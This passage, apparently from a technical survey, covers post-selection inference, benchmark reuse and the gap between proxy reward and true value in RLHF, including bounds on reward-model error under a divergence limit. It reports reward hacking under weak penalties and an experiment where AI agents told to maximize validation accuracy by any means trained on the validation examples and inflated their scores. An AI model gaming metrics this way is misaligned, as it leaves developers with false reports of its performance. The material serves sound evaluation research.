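The zoom correction relies on a weaker assumption, needing only an upper limit on the probability that each error exceeds any given size. If people judge 1,000 responses from each policy as acceptable or not, Hoeffding's inequality gives such a limit without assuming normality. But for a million policies, the 95% Bonferroni interval then extends 9.4 percentage points in each direction, and the zoom correction improves its lower end only if some policies trail the winner by more than 37 points. A search that concentrates on promising policies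 will produce many candidates much closer than that, so the zoom interval will often be no better than Bonferroni's. For a learned proxy reward, even a limit on the error probabilities may be unavailable.

The hybrid method also requires the developer to report the candidate with the highest estimate. In the earlier table, a winning estimate of 3 with a runner-up at 2.8 became −0.20 after correction. A developer might then keep the old policy or pick something else. Andrews and colleagues warn that choosing again based on corrected estimates changes the selection rule, so the new choice needs a further correction.

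The zoom correction is more flexible. Its test covers the whole list of true values, so it also gives a valid interval for any other candidate on the list, however the developer picks it. Suppose candidate $j$ trails the winner by $g$, and the winner's own interval extends $r_l$ below its estimate and $r_u$ above it. The lower end for candidate $j$ is then the smaller of

$$X_j - r_l \quad\text{and}\quad X_j - g - r_u.$$

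In the worked case, a developer might prefer the runner-up, whose estimate is 14, because it is cheaper to run. Its interval runs from 10.76 to 16.26, compared with 10.52 to 17.48 for Bonferroni. The lower end is only slightly higher than Bonferroni's, and for a candidate more than about 1.24 behind the winner it would be lower. The developer cannot compare the two intervals and then report the better one, because that would be another selection.

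This helps when a search scores every candidate on the list but returns one slightly below the top. If the search stops early, the highest estimate on the list and the gap $g$ may be unknown. The developer can then use a Bonferroni interval that counts every candidate the search could have scored.

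## Searches that return to the same data many times

A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate the first time a developer uses it, but most developers use it repeatedly. They test a model, change something in response to the score, test again, and report the best result after a few hundred rounds. Computer scientists call this adaptive data analysis because each test can depend on every earlier answer from the same data. Simultaneous intervals would have to cover every model the search could have reached, and usually nobody can list them all. The remedies therefore limit how much the developer can learn from each test.

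### A vote among random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how quickly repeated submissions can make scores on a held-out set unreliable. Suppose a test has $n$ yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new questions. A developer submits $k$ classifiers that guess at random and keeps those that score above 50%. The developer then submits another classifier that answers each question by a majority vote of those kept.

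The score of a random classifier has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and the scores above one half exceed it by about $0.4/\sqrt n$ on average. On any one question, each kept classifier is therefore right with probability $1/2 + 0.4/\sqrt n$. About $k/2$ classifiers vote, so the number of correct votes is on average $0.2k/\sqrt n$ more than half, with a standard deviation of about $0.35\sqrt k$. Dividing one by the other gives the apparent accuracy of the vote:

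$$\Phi\!\left(0.56\sqrt{k/n}\right) \approx \frac12 + 0.23\sqrt{k/n},$$

where the approximation holds if $k$ is much smaller than $n$. If the developer had simply reported the best of the $k$ random classifiers, the excess would have been of order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. For a test with 10,000 questions, the apparent accuracies are:

| Random classifiers $k$ | Best of the $k$ | Majority vote of those above 50% |
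|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% |
| 100,000 | 52.2% | 96.3% |

The true accuracy is 50% throughout. Each kept classifier scores only about 0.4 percentage points above that by chance, but the vote combines the chance gains of all of them, while picking the best classifier uses the gain of only one. The attack needs just one submission that depends on earlier scores.

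Counting the possible outcomes gives the same rate. Hoeffding's inequality and a Bonferroni correction show that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the scores of $N$ classifiers fixed in advance are all within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of their true accuracies. For the original $k$ classifiers, $N = k$ and the margin grows like $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. The vote depends on $k$ yes-or-no facts, namely whether each score was above 50%, so the developer could have ended up with any of $2^k$ classifiers. With $N = 2^k$, the margin is about $0.59\sqrt{k/n}$.

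The same thing can happen to an analyst who doesn't intend to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated 10,000 attributes with no relation to a yes-or-no label, and split the data into a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples each. Their analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, but 50% on fresh data. The held-out set was no longer an independent test because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

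### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst has full access to the training set, and can ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy. For each request, the program does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
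2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it has added some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus fresh noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, because the noise in the answers limits how much any single held-out record can affect them. A search overfits by adapting to the particular records in the held-out set, and the answers reveal too little about those records for this to happen. The guarantee still holds after any calculation on the answers, so it doesn't depend on the analyst's method.

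In the simulation with 10,000 useless attributes, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 4 percentage points. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak relation to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The number of requests can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them overfit the training set. But the theorem's constants are large. For 1,000 answers that are all within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability, and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 69 million held-out examples, compared with about 2,100 if all 1,000 requests were fixed in advance. The experiment used far less noise than the proof requires, so its success is evidence about that simulation and does not follow from the theorem.

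### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a remedy, the Ladder, for competitions where participants repeatedly submit models to a leaderboard. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step $\eta$, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it shows the old score again. In the coin-flip example with 10,000 questions and a step of 5 points, a random classifier would have to score more than ten standard deviations above its expected score to replace a best score of 50%, so the developer would learn almost nothing.

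Blum and Hardt prove that this works by counting the possible histories. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ improvements. The times and scores of these improvements determine everything the leaderboard showed. Recording them with $\eta = 0.05$ takes at most about 360 bits for 1,000 submissions and 580 bits for a million. Each history leads to one next submission, so a Bonferroni correction over all histories covers every model the participant could have submitted.

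A smaller step makes the displayed score more precise but lets it improve more times. With the best step size, the error for $k$ submissions and $n$ test questions is of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. No method can do better than order $(\ln k/n)^{1/2}$, even if the submissions are fixed in advance. For 10,000 test questions, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 points after a million. These bounds hardly grow with the number of submissions, but they are too wide to rank good models.

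The Ladder did much better in simulations. Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack against a version of the Ladder that sets its step size automatically, using 4,000 hidden labels. The Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the best of $k$ random classifiers, whereas a leaderboard that showed every score to five decimal places was badly biased. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original.

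The Ladder achieves this by giving accurate scores only to submissions that set a record. Scoring every submission accurately is much harder. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do it for more than about $n^2$ adaptively chosen submissions.

### One bit per submission

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the Ladder's answer to a single bit, which tells the search whether the new model beat the best so far. Before the search starts, the developer fixes a maximum number of submissions $T$ and a maximum number of improvements $K$. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are at most $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possible histories up to the $j$-th improvement. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the score at every improvement is then within

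$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\left(2K\binom{T-1}{j-1}/\alpha\right)}{2n}}$$

of that model's true accuracy.

Bertran and colleagues use 50 submissions and seven improvements, with 5,000 held-out examples in their worked example. The 95% margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. The same inequality gives a margin of 1.9 points for a single model tested once and 2.8 points for 50 models fixed in advance. A sharper inequality shrinks the margins by up to about half for accurate classifiers.

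This correction applies even if the developer knows nothing about how the search works, unlike the earlier correction for the prompt-writing program. Once the training data and the search's random numbers are fixed, each history of bits leads to one model, so the developer only has to count the possible histories.

Bertran and colleagues had AI research agents, built on Anthropic's Claude, develop models for eight tasks. On all eight tasks, agents that received only one bit of feedback per submission did as well as agents that received full numerical scores, or slightly better.

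### Intervals after a stable selection

Zrnic and Jordan (2020), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, use ideas from differential privacy to correct ordinary confidence intervals. They compare the actual selection $\hat S$ with a guess $\hat S_0$ by someone who knows the selection rule and the data's distribution but has not seen the data. In the simplest form of their definition, a rule is $\eta$-stable if, for every possible dataset, no set of outcomes is more than $e^\eta$ times as likely under the actual selection as under the guess. (This $\eta$ is unrelated to the Ladder's step.) The full definition allows small exceptions, which add to the error rate.

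The guess is independent of the data, so an ordinary interval for the guessed candidate misses with its stated probability. If that probability is $\alpha e^{-\eta}$, then

$$P(\text{the interval for } \hat S \text{ misses}) \le e^{\eta}\, P(\text{the interval for } \hat S_0 \text{ misses}) \le e^{\eta}\cdot\alpha e^{-\eta} = \alpha.$$

The Bonferroni correction is a special case. A uniform random guess selects each of $m$ candidates with probability $1/m$. Any selection rule chooses a given candidate with probability at most 1, which is $m$ times as large, so every rule is $(\ln m)$-stable and the corrected error level is $\alpha/m$. A rule that depends less on the data needs a smaller correction, and one that ignores the data needs none.

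Zrnic and Jordan make the choice of a winner more stable by adding artificial noise to each estimate before choosing, then compute the interval from the original estimate. With 100 candidates and $\eta = 1$, the 95% interval extends 2.60 standard errors in each direction, compared with 3.48 for Bonferroni. But the noise has a standard deviation of about ten standard errors, so a candidate must be about 30 standard errors ahead to win half the time. When the errors are normal with a known variance, data thinning gives an interval of the same width using noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.15 standard errors.

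In Zrnic and Jordan's simulations of choosing a predictor for a regression with 50 observations, their method made better choices than ordinary data splitting, with intervals of similar width. It can also handle dependent observations and doesn't require normal errors. Differential privacy helps with repeated searches because, as Dwork and colleagues explain, a sequence of differentially private steps is itself differentially private, though with a weaker guarantee, even when each step depends on earlier results.

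### Bias and information

Adding noise, hiding small improvements and answering with one bit all reduce the amount of information about the errors that reaches the final choice. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a bound directly in terms of this information. Let $X = (X_1, \dots, X_m)$ be the estimates, and suppose that their errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $S$ is the selected candidate, then

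$$\left|E[X_S - \theta_S]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(S; X)}.$$

$I(S;X)$ is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, measured with natural logarithms. It is zero if the choice is independent of the estimates, as in data splitting, and the bound then implies that there is no bias.

The bound holds because a biased selection changes the distribution of the selected estimate. If candidate $i$'s error averages $b_i$ among the datasets where it wins, then the error's distribution on those datasets has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least $b_i^2/(2\sigma^2)$ from its usual distribution. The average of these divergences over the possible winners is at most the mutual information $I(S;X)$, so the overall bias $b$ satisfies $b^2/(2\sigma^2) \le I(S;X)$.

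For a choice among $m$ candidates, the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the choice, $H(S)$, and entropy is largest when all candidates are equally likely to win:

$$I(S;X) \le H(S) \le \ln m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \left|E[X_S - \theta_S]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}.$$

This is the bound on the winner's curse from the table for tied candidates. For 100 candidates, the bound is 3.03 standard errors and the actual bias is 2.51.

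When one candidate is ahead, the entropy falls, which lowers the bound. In the earlier example with one candidate at 4 and 99 at zero, the best candidate wins 91% of the time, so the entropy is about 0.72 and the bound about 1.2. The actual bias is 0.38, so the bound moves in the right direction but is about three times too large.

The bound also applies to searches with many rounds. If a search receives at most $b$ bits from the data, the mutual information is at most $b\ln 2$, and the bias is at most $1.18\,\sigma\sqrt b$. In the coin-flip example, the developer used $k$ bits and $\sigma$ is $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the bound is again $0.59\sqrt{k/n}$.

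This bound limits the average error and, unlike the margins from counting histories, doesn't give a confidence interval. It is also hard to apply to a past search, because nobody knows how many bits of information a person got from looking at a plot. That number is known when a mechanism limits the answers in advance.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Popular benchmarks seem to have remained useful after years of reuse, although the theory suggests they should not have. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new test images for ImageNet, a much-used image-recognition benchmark, in the same way as the original ones. As Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) summarize the results in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, accuracy fell by 11–14%, and by 3–15% in a similar replication of a smaller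 benchmark, CIFAR-10. However, most of the drop seems to have come from differences between the old and new images. The models also kept almost the same ranking, whereas the most heavily tuned ones should have slipped down it if researchers had fitted their models to quirks of the old test set. A study of over a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues measured how tuning on the test set affects reported results. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, drawing 30 random settings for each run, and compared choosing the best setting on the test set with choosing it on a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10, using the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points. In 48% of those runs, both methods gave the same reported accuracy, nearly always because the same setting was best on both sets. On a small language benchmark,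 the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. The top-ranked model stayed the same on every benchmark. The team encourages researchers to report test-set tuning openly.

The study used random search, which draws all its settings without looking at any scores, so it doesn't show that adaptive reuse is harmless. It belongs in the "best of the $k$" column of the table above, where the theory also predicts small gains. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that searches which learn from earlier results could overfit more.

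The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments learned from earlier results, in some cases over several hundred rounds with full numerical scores. Their validation scores still stayed close to their scores on data they never queried. Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful strategies can be described briefly. They had another agent summarize each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model did as well as the original or came within 5% of it. A strategy that fits into 32 tokens cannot contain much information about the validation set, but the guarantee that follows from this is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows a gap of about 20 points between the validation score and the score on unqueried data.

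Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who react only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

Both explanations depend on how the search behaves, and an optimizer may behave differently. When Bertran and colleagues told their agents to maximize validation accuracy by any means and gave them the validation examples, the agents often trained on those examples. In some tasks the experimenters also made memorization more rewarding, such as by using smaller validation sets. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries could not reproduce any of these 38 results. Failure to reproduce a result from its summary therefore worked as a test for overfitting, with false alarms at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

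### Several criteria and private tests

Language-model benchmarks often report scores on several tasks, so a model can set a record in many ways. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that let users choose how to weight the tasks. For any fixed number of tasks, the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows like $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions, just as it does for one task. But once the number of tasks reaches the order of $\ln k$, the worst case requires data in proportion to $\sqrt k$, as much as would be needed to answer every submission accurately.

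They also attacked copies of four real benchmarks with a version of the voting trick. Each submission sent each prompt to one of two existing models, chosen at random, and the final submission combined the earlier ones that had looked good. In one setting, the attacker saw a submission's overall average only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

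| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 61% | 100% |

A false winner ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. Showing only new records gave poor protection by itself, because even tiny improvements counted as records. When Allouah and Duchi required improvements of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8% with overall records but only to 67% with task scores. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. A search that deliberately combines small gains across criteria is more like their attack than like a researcher waiting for a clear improvement.

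Developers can also inflate scores without adaptive reuse, by testing several models in private and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard allowed some companies to do this. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers had submitted competing models. To see the effect of chance alone, the team submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. At that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

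This is the ordinary winner's curse. A Bonferroni correction would account for it if the leaderboard published the number of private tests. Singh and colleagues recommend banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting private tests.

### Budgets for an optimizer

The guarantees from counting histories still hold when an optimizer runs the search, because they assume nothing about how it uses the answers. They require a stated limit on the number of rounds and on the information released in each, but the limit can be high. With the one-bit Ladder and 5,000 held-out examples, going from 50 submissions and seven improvements to 1,000 submissions and 20 improvements raises the final margin from 4.7 to about 9.9 points. About 22,000 examples would bring the margin back to 4.7 points, so 20 times as many submissions require less than five times as much data.

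Every access to the held-out data must also go through the same mechanism. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds $M$ accounts, the amount of data the Ladder needs to keep the same accuracy grows in proportion to $M$. Parallel AI agents raise the same problem. If 100 agents each use the one-bit Ladder separately and the developer reports the best final model, the margin rises from 4.7 to 5.2 points. If the agents share what they learn, the developer has to count their combined histories, and the margin rises to about 41 points.

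Information about the test data can also reach the search without any query, and no budget on reported scores accounts for this. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 38.2% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that a model has already seen the questions in training. On Chatbot Arena, companies that host their own models receive users' prompts. Singh and colleagues found that training on such data could raise a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

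Training a policy against a reward model uses far more feedback than these budgets allow, since each of many thousands of steps uses numerical scores for a batch of responses. The developer can still apply a mechanism to the outer loop, where they choose between finished runs or change the training settings, if the held-out data was not used to train the policy or the reward model.

This works best when the held-out data have stored answers, like exam questions, because the developer can score each new policy without more human work. If people have to judge every new policy's responses anyway, the developer can usually draw fresh prompts for each round with little extra effort. Because each test then uses new data, the developer only has to correct for the number of rounds.

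## What a proxy reward says about the policy chosen to maximize it

All the guarantees so far apply to the quantity the developer measures. When a reward model produces the scores, that quantity is the average proxy reward, and even a valid interval for it can be far from the policy value.

### From human preferences to a reported score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline in statistical terms. It starts with preference data, which annotators produce by reading a prompt with two responses and picking the better one. In one example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The annotator prefers another model's longer answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources.

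The developer then fits a reward model $\hat r(x,y)$, which gives a score to response $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, under which the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

A reward difference of 1 means that annotators prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Fitting selects the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. Adding the same number to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so preference data cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. A proxy reward can therefore estimate how much better a policy is than the one the search started from, but not how good it is in absolute terms.

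Next comes the search. Besides best-of-N, a common method is to train the policy to maximize its average proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$E_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = E_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A response whose score is 1 too high gets an undeserved factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is 2.7 for $\lambda = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\lambda = 0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this exponential dependence to explain why a weak penalty leads to reward hacking. The developer then reports the chosen policy's average proxy reward on some set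 of prompts.

### Three sources of error

Let $V(\pi)$ be the policy value, $W(\pi)$ the policy's expected proxy reward, and $\hat W(\pi)$ the reported average. Let $W_\infty(\pi)$ be the expected reward under the model that the developer would have fitted with unlimited preference data of the same kind, meaning the same sorts of prompts, responses and annotators. On a common scale,

$$\hat W - V = \underbrace{(\hat W - W)}_{\text{evaluation error}} + \underbrace{(W - W_\infty)}_{\text{fitting error}} + \underbrace{(W_\infty - V)}_{\text{systematic error}}.$$

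**Evaluation error** arises because the developer scores a limited number of responses. Data splitting, simultaneous intervals and the limits on repeated queries all control it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds this error for a policy fixed before the evaluation, with rewards between 0 and 1. With 1,000 prompts, ten responses to each and no penalty in the score, the 95% bound is about 0.062. About 0.047 of that comes from sampling only 1,000 prompts and would remain even with infinitely many responses to each.

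**Fitting error** arises because the preference dataset is limited. The earlier guarantees apply if we treat the preference labels as the random data. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features of the response and the developer estimates the weights. A policy's proxy value is a weighted combination of these $d$ estimates, so Scheffé's method covers every policy at once. With the 4,096 features that a language model such as Mistral 7B provides, the multiplier is about 65. Alternatively, the developer could split the preference data, search with a reward model fitted to one part, and score the chosen policy with a second model fitted to the other. The search cannot have exploited the second model's fitting errors, but those errors may still be large for a policy whose responses are unlike anything in the data.

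*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures fitting error by how much a limited dataset worsens the reward model's prediction loss. It bounds this error for ordinary fitting and for a method that gives more weight to comparisons resembling the current policy's responses. Even when the error is small, the best available reward model can still be wrong.

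**Systematic error** is error that more data of the same kind would not remove. In the South African example, the preferred answer is both correct and longer. If correct answers are usually longer in the data, a reward model may learn to reward length, and more such pairs would only reinforce this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents this as a proxy $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is how acceptable a response really is and $s$ is a spurious feature that annotators' choices happened to reward. The paper includes an example where the proxy looks predictive in training but optimizing it lowers the true acceptance rate.

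None of the earlier methods covers systematic error. Each calculates how much an estimate would vary if the same data collection were repeated, and systematic error would be the same every time.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues point to another source of error, which is that comparisons record which response is better but not by how much. The proxy can therefore be arbitrarily far from the true reward even when its loss is as low as possible. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the size of the difference in reward can be inferred from the share of annotators who disagree. But when everyone agrees, differences of 10 and 1,000 fit the data almost equally well.

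A reward model gives each response one number, so it cannot represent preferences that go in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A general preference model can, because it estimates each pair separately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares the two when there are $K$ responses and a fixed number of labels for each pair. If a single reward describes the preferences, the reward model pools all $K-1$ comparisons involving a response, and the bound on its largest error is smaller than the general model's by a factor of order $\sqrt K$. Assuming a single reward therefore reduces the fitting error but introduces a systematic error if the assumption is false.

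Averaging several reward models has a similar limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward of the policy trained on the average of $n$ models approaches that of the ideal policy at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, provided that the models' errors average to zero. They leave systematic biases to future work. If all the models share an error with standard deviation 1 and each also has an independent error of the same size, averaging ten models reduces the standard deviation of the total error from 1.41 to 1.05, and no number of models brings it below 1.

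### A valid interval for the proxy value

Suppose 100 policies all have a true value of 0. Policy $i$ has a proxy error $e_i$, drawn once from a standard normal distribution and then held fixed, so its proxy value is also $e_i$. The developer scores each policy on a sample of prompts, which adds evaluation noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and picks the policy with the highest score.

On average, the winner scores 2.52 and has a proxy value of 2.50. The developer then scores the winner again on fresh prompts, with the same amount of noise. The 95% interval from the new score is typically about $2.5 \pm 0.2$. It contains the winner's proxy value in 95% of evaluations but almost never contains the true value of 0.

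Data splitting removed only the 0.02 of winner's curse that came from evaluation noise. The other 2.50 is also a winner's curse, because the search favored policies with high proxy errors. Fresh prompts cannot reveal it, since each policy has the same proxy error on the new prompts as on the old ones. A larger evaluation would not help either, since a hundred times as many prompts would only narrow the interval to about $2.5 \pm 0.02$.

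A Bonferroni interval that counts all 100 policies extends 0.35 either way and has the same problem. If the developer knew that the proxy errors had a standard deviation of 1, they could treat the errors as part of the noise. The Bonferroni interval would then extend 3.5 either way and usually include 0. But the developer can't learn the standard deviation from the scores, because the same scores could have come from a perfect proxy and policies that really differ.

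A second reward model, fitted to new preference data, would help show whether the errors came from fitting or were systematic. If they all came from fitting, the winner's score under the second model would average 0. If they were all systematic, it would be about 2.5 again. If the two kinds of error had equal variance, it would average about 1.25, even though the true value is still 0.

Proxy and true reward also diverge in experiments with language models. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, applied best-of-N to 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using three language models. As N increased, the proxy score of the selected answers kept rising, while their accuracy peaked and then fell. In a similar experiment, *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that accuracy fell from 79.3% at the best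 N to 71.5% at N = 512. On a harder set of reasoning problems unlike school mathematics, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. An interval for the average proxy score would have been valid at every N, but it would have shown steady improvement even as accuracy fell.

### Too many responses to count

If a simultaneous bound covered the proxy's errors on every possible response, it would also cover every policy's average error, because that average is never larger than the policy's largest error on a single response.

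The difficulty is the number of responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ responses of 100 tokens, or about $10^{470}$. The multiplier is roughly

$$\sqrt{2\ln 50{,}000^{100}} = \sqrt{200 \times 10.82} \approx 46.5.$$

If the proxy's error on a typical response has the same standard deviation as the true reward, an interval of 46.5 standard deviations either way is too wide to be useful. Longer responses widen it further. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number of possible token sequences for one reward model at more than $10^{2000}$, which gives a multiplier of about 96. The calculation also relies on an assumption that nobody could check, that the errors follow a normal distribution out to events with a probability of 1 in $10^{470}$.

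Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish that the starting policy would almost never produce. A bound that accounts for this can be much smaller.

### What a limit on divergence buys

Let $e = \hat r - r$ be the proxy's error on a response, where $r$ is the true reward. Suppose that under the starting policy the errors average zero and are sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$, meaning that for every number $t$,

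$$E_{\pi_0}[e^{t e}] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2},$$

where the base of the exponentials is the usual constant 2.718. Normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfy this with equality. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses a standard inequality to bound how far a policy can raise a sub-Gaussian reward. The same argument works for the error.

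For any policy $\pi$ and any $t > 0$,

$$t\,E_\pi[e] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = E_\pi\!\left[\ln\!\left(e^{te}\,\frac{\pi_0}{\pi}\right)\right] \le \ln E_\pi\!\left[e^{te}\,\frac{\pi_0}{\pi}\right] \le \ln E_{\pi_0}[e^{te}] \le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The next step replaces an average over $\pi$ by one over $\pi_0$, since the ratio $\pi_0/\pi$ cancels the probabilities of $\pi$. Dividing by $t$ gives

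$$E_\pi[e] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice, $t = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, gives

$$E_\pi[e] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The proof doesn't depend on how $\pi$ was found, so the bound holds even if the optimizer can query the proxy without limit or knows all of the proxy's errors. The bound has the same form as Russo and Zou's, with the divergence in place of the mutual information. It also explains the multiplier of 46.5. If the starting policy gave every 100-token sequence the same probability, a policy that always produced one particular sequence would have a divergence of $\ln 50{,}000^{100}$, and the square root of twice that is about 46.5.

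For best-of-N, the divergence is easy to calculate. Rank the starting policy's responses by proxy reward, so that a random response has a rank $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $N$ ranks has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln(Nu^{N-1})\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This is exact if no two responses tie, and otherwise an upper bound, as Mroueh proves under fairly general conditions. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where the bound is far too high. With two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for any $N$.

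For best-of-256, the formula gives $5.55 - 1.00 = 4.55$, so the average error is at most $\sqrt{2 \times 4.55}\,\sigma$, or about $3.0\sigma$. If the errors are exactly normal and the proxy is pure error, the average error is the expected maximum of 256 normal draws, about $2.8\sigma$, so the bound is nearly as small as it could be.

It also gives a lower limit on the true improvement over the starting policy:

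$$V(\pi)-V(\pi_0) \ge W(\pi)-W(\pi_0)-\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and normal, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. Best-of-256 then raises the proxy reward by about $4.0\sigma$, so the true reward must rise by at least $1.0\sigma$. It actually rises by $2.0\sigma$, because half of the proxy's gain comes from the true reward.

The lower limit therefore depends on how much proxy reward a method gains for a given divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-N with two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-N came close to the highest possible proxy gain at every divergence, while both training algorithms fell well short. Best-of-N thus gives the better lower limit for the same divergence and $\sigma$.

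The error can be large even when the divergence is small if the proxy was already wrong about common responses. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the starting policy gives each of three outputs a probability of one third, and the proxy overrates one of them by 1. Raising the probability of an accurately scored output to 70% gives a divergence of 0.28 and lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the overrated output's probability to 40% gives a divergence of only 0.013 but increases the average error to 0.40. The bound limits the worst error a search could produce at a given divergence, but the actual error depends on which outputs gain probability.

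### Where the assumptions fail

The scale $\sigma$ is usually unknown. If true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the errors lie between −1 and 1, and $\sigma = 1$ is always large enough. But with $\sigma = 1$, the bound improves on the obvious limit of 1 only when $N$ is at most 3. To justify a smaller $\sigma$, a developer needs true-reward labels on a sample of the starting policy's responses.

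Such a sample provides little information about rare responses. Best-of-256 mostly selects responses from about the top 1% of scores, and a few thousand labels include some of those. But a trained policy with a divergence of 20 from the starting policy could produce nothing but responses of a kind that the starting policy would give once in 485 million attempts.

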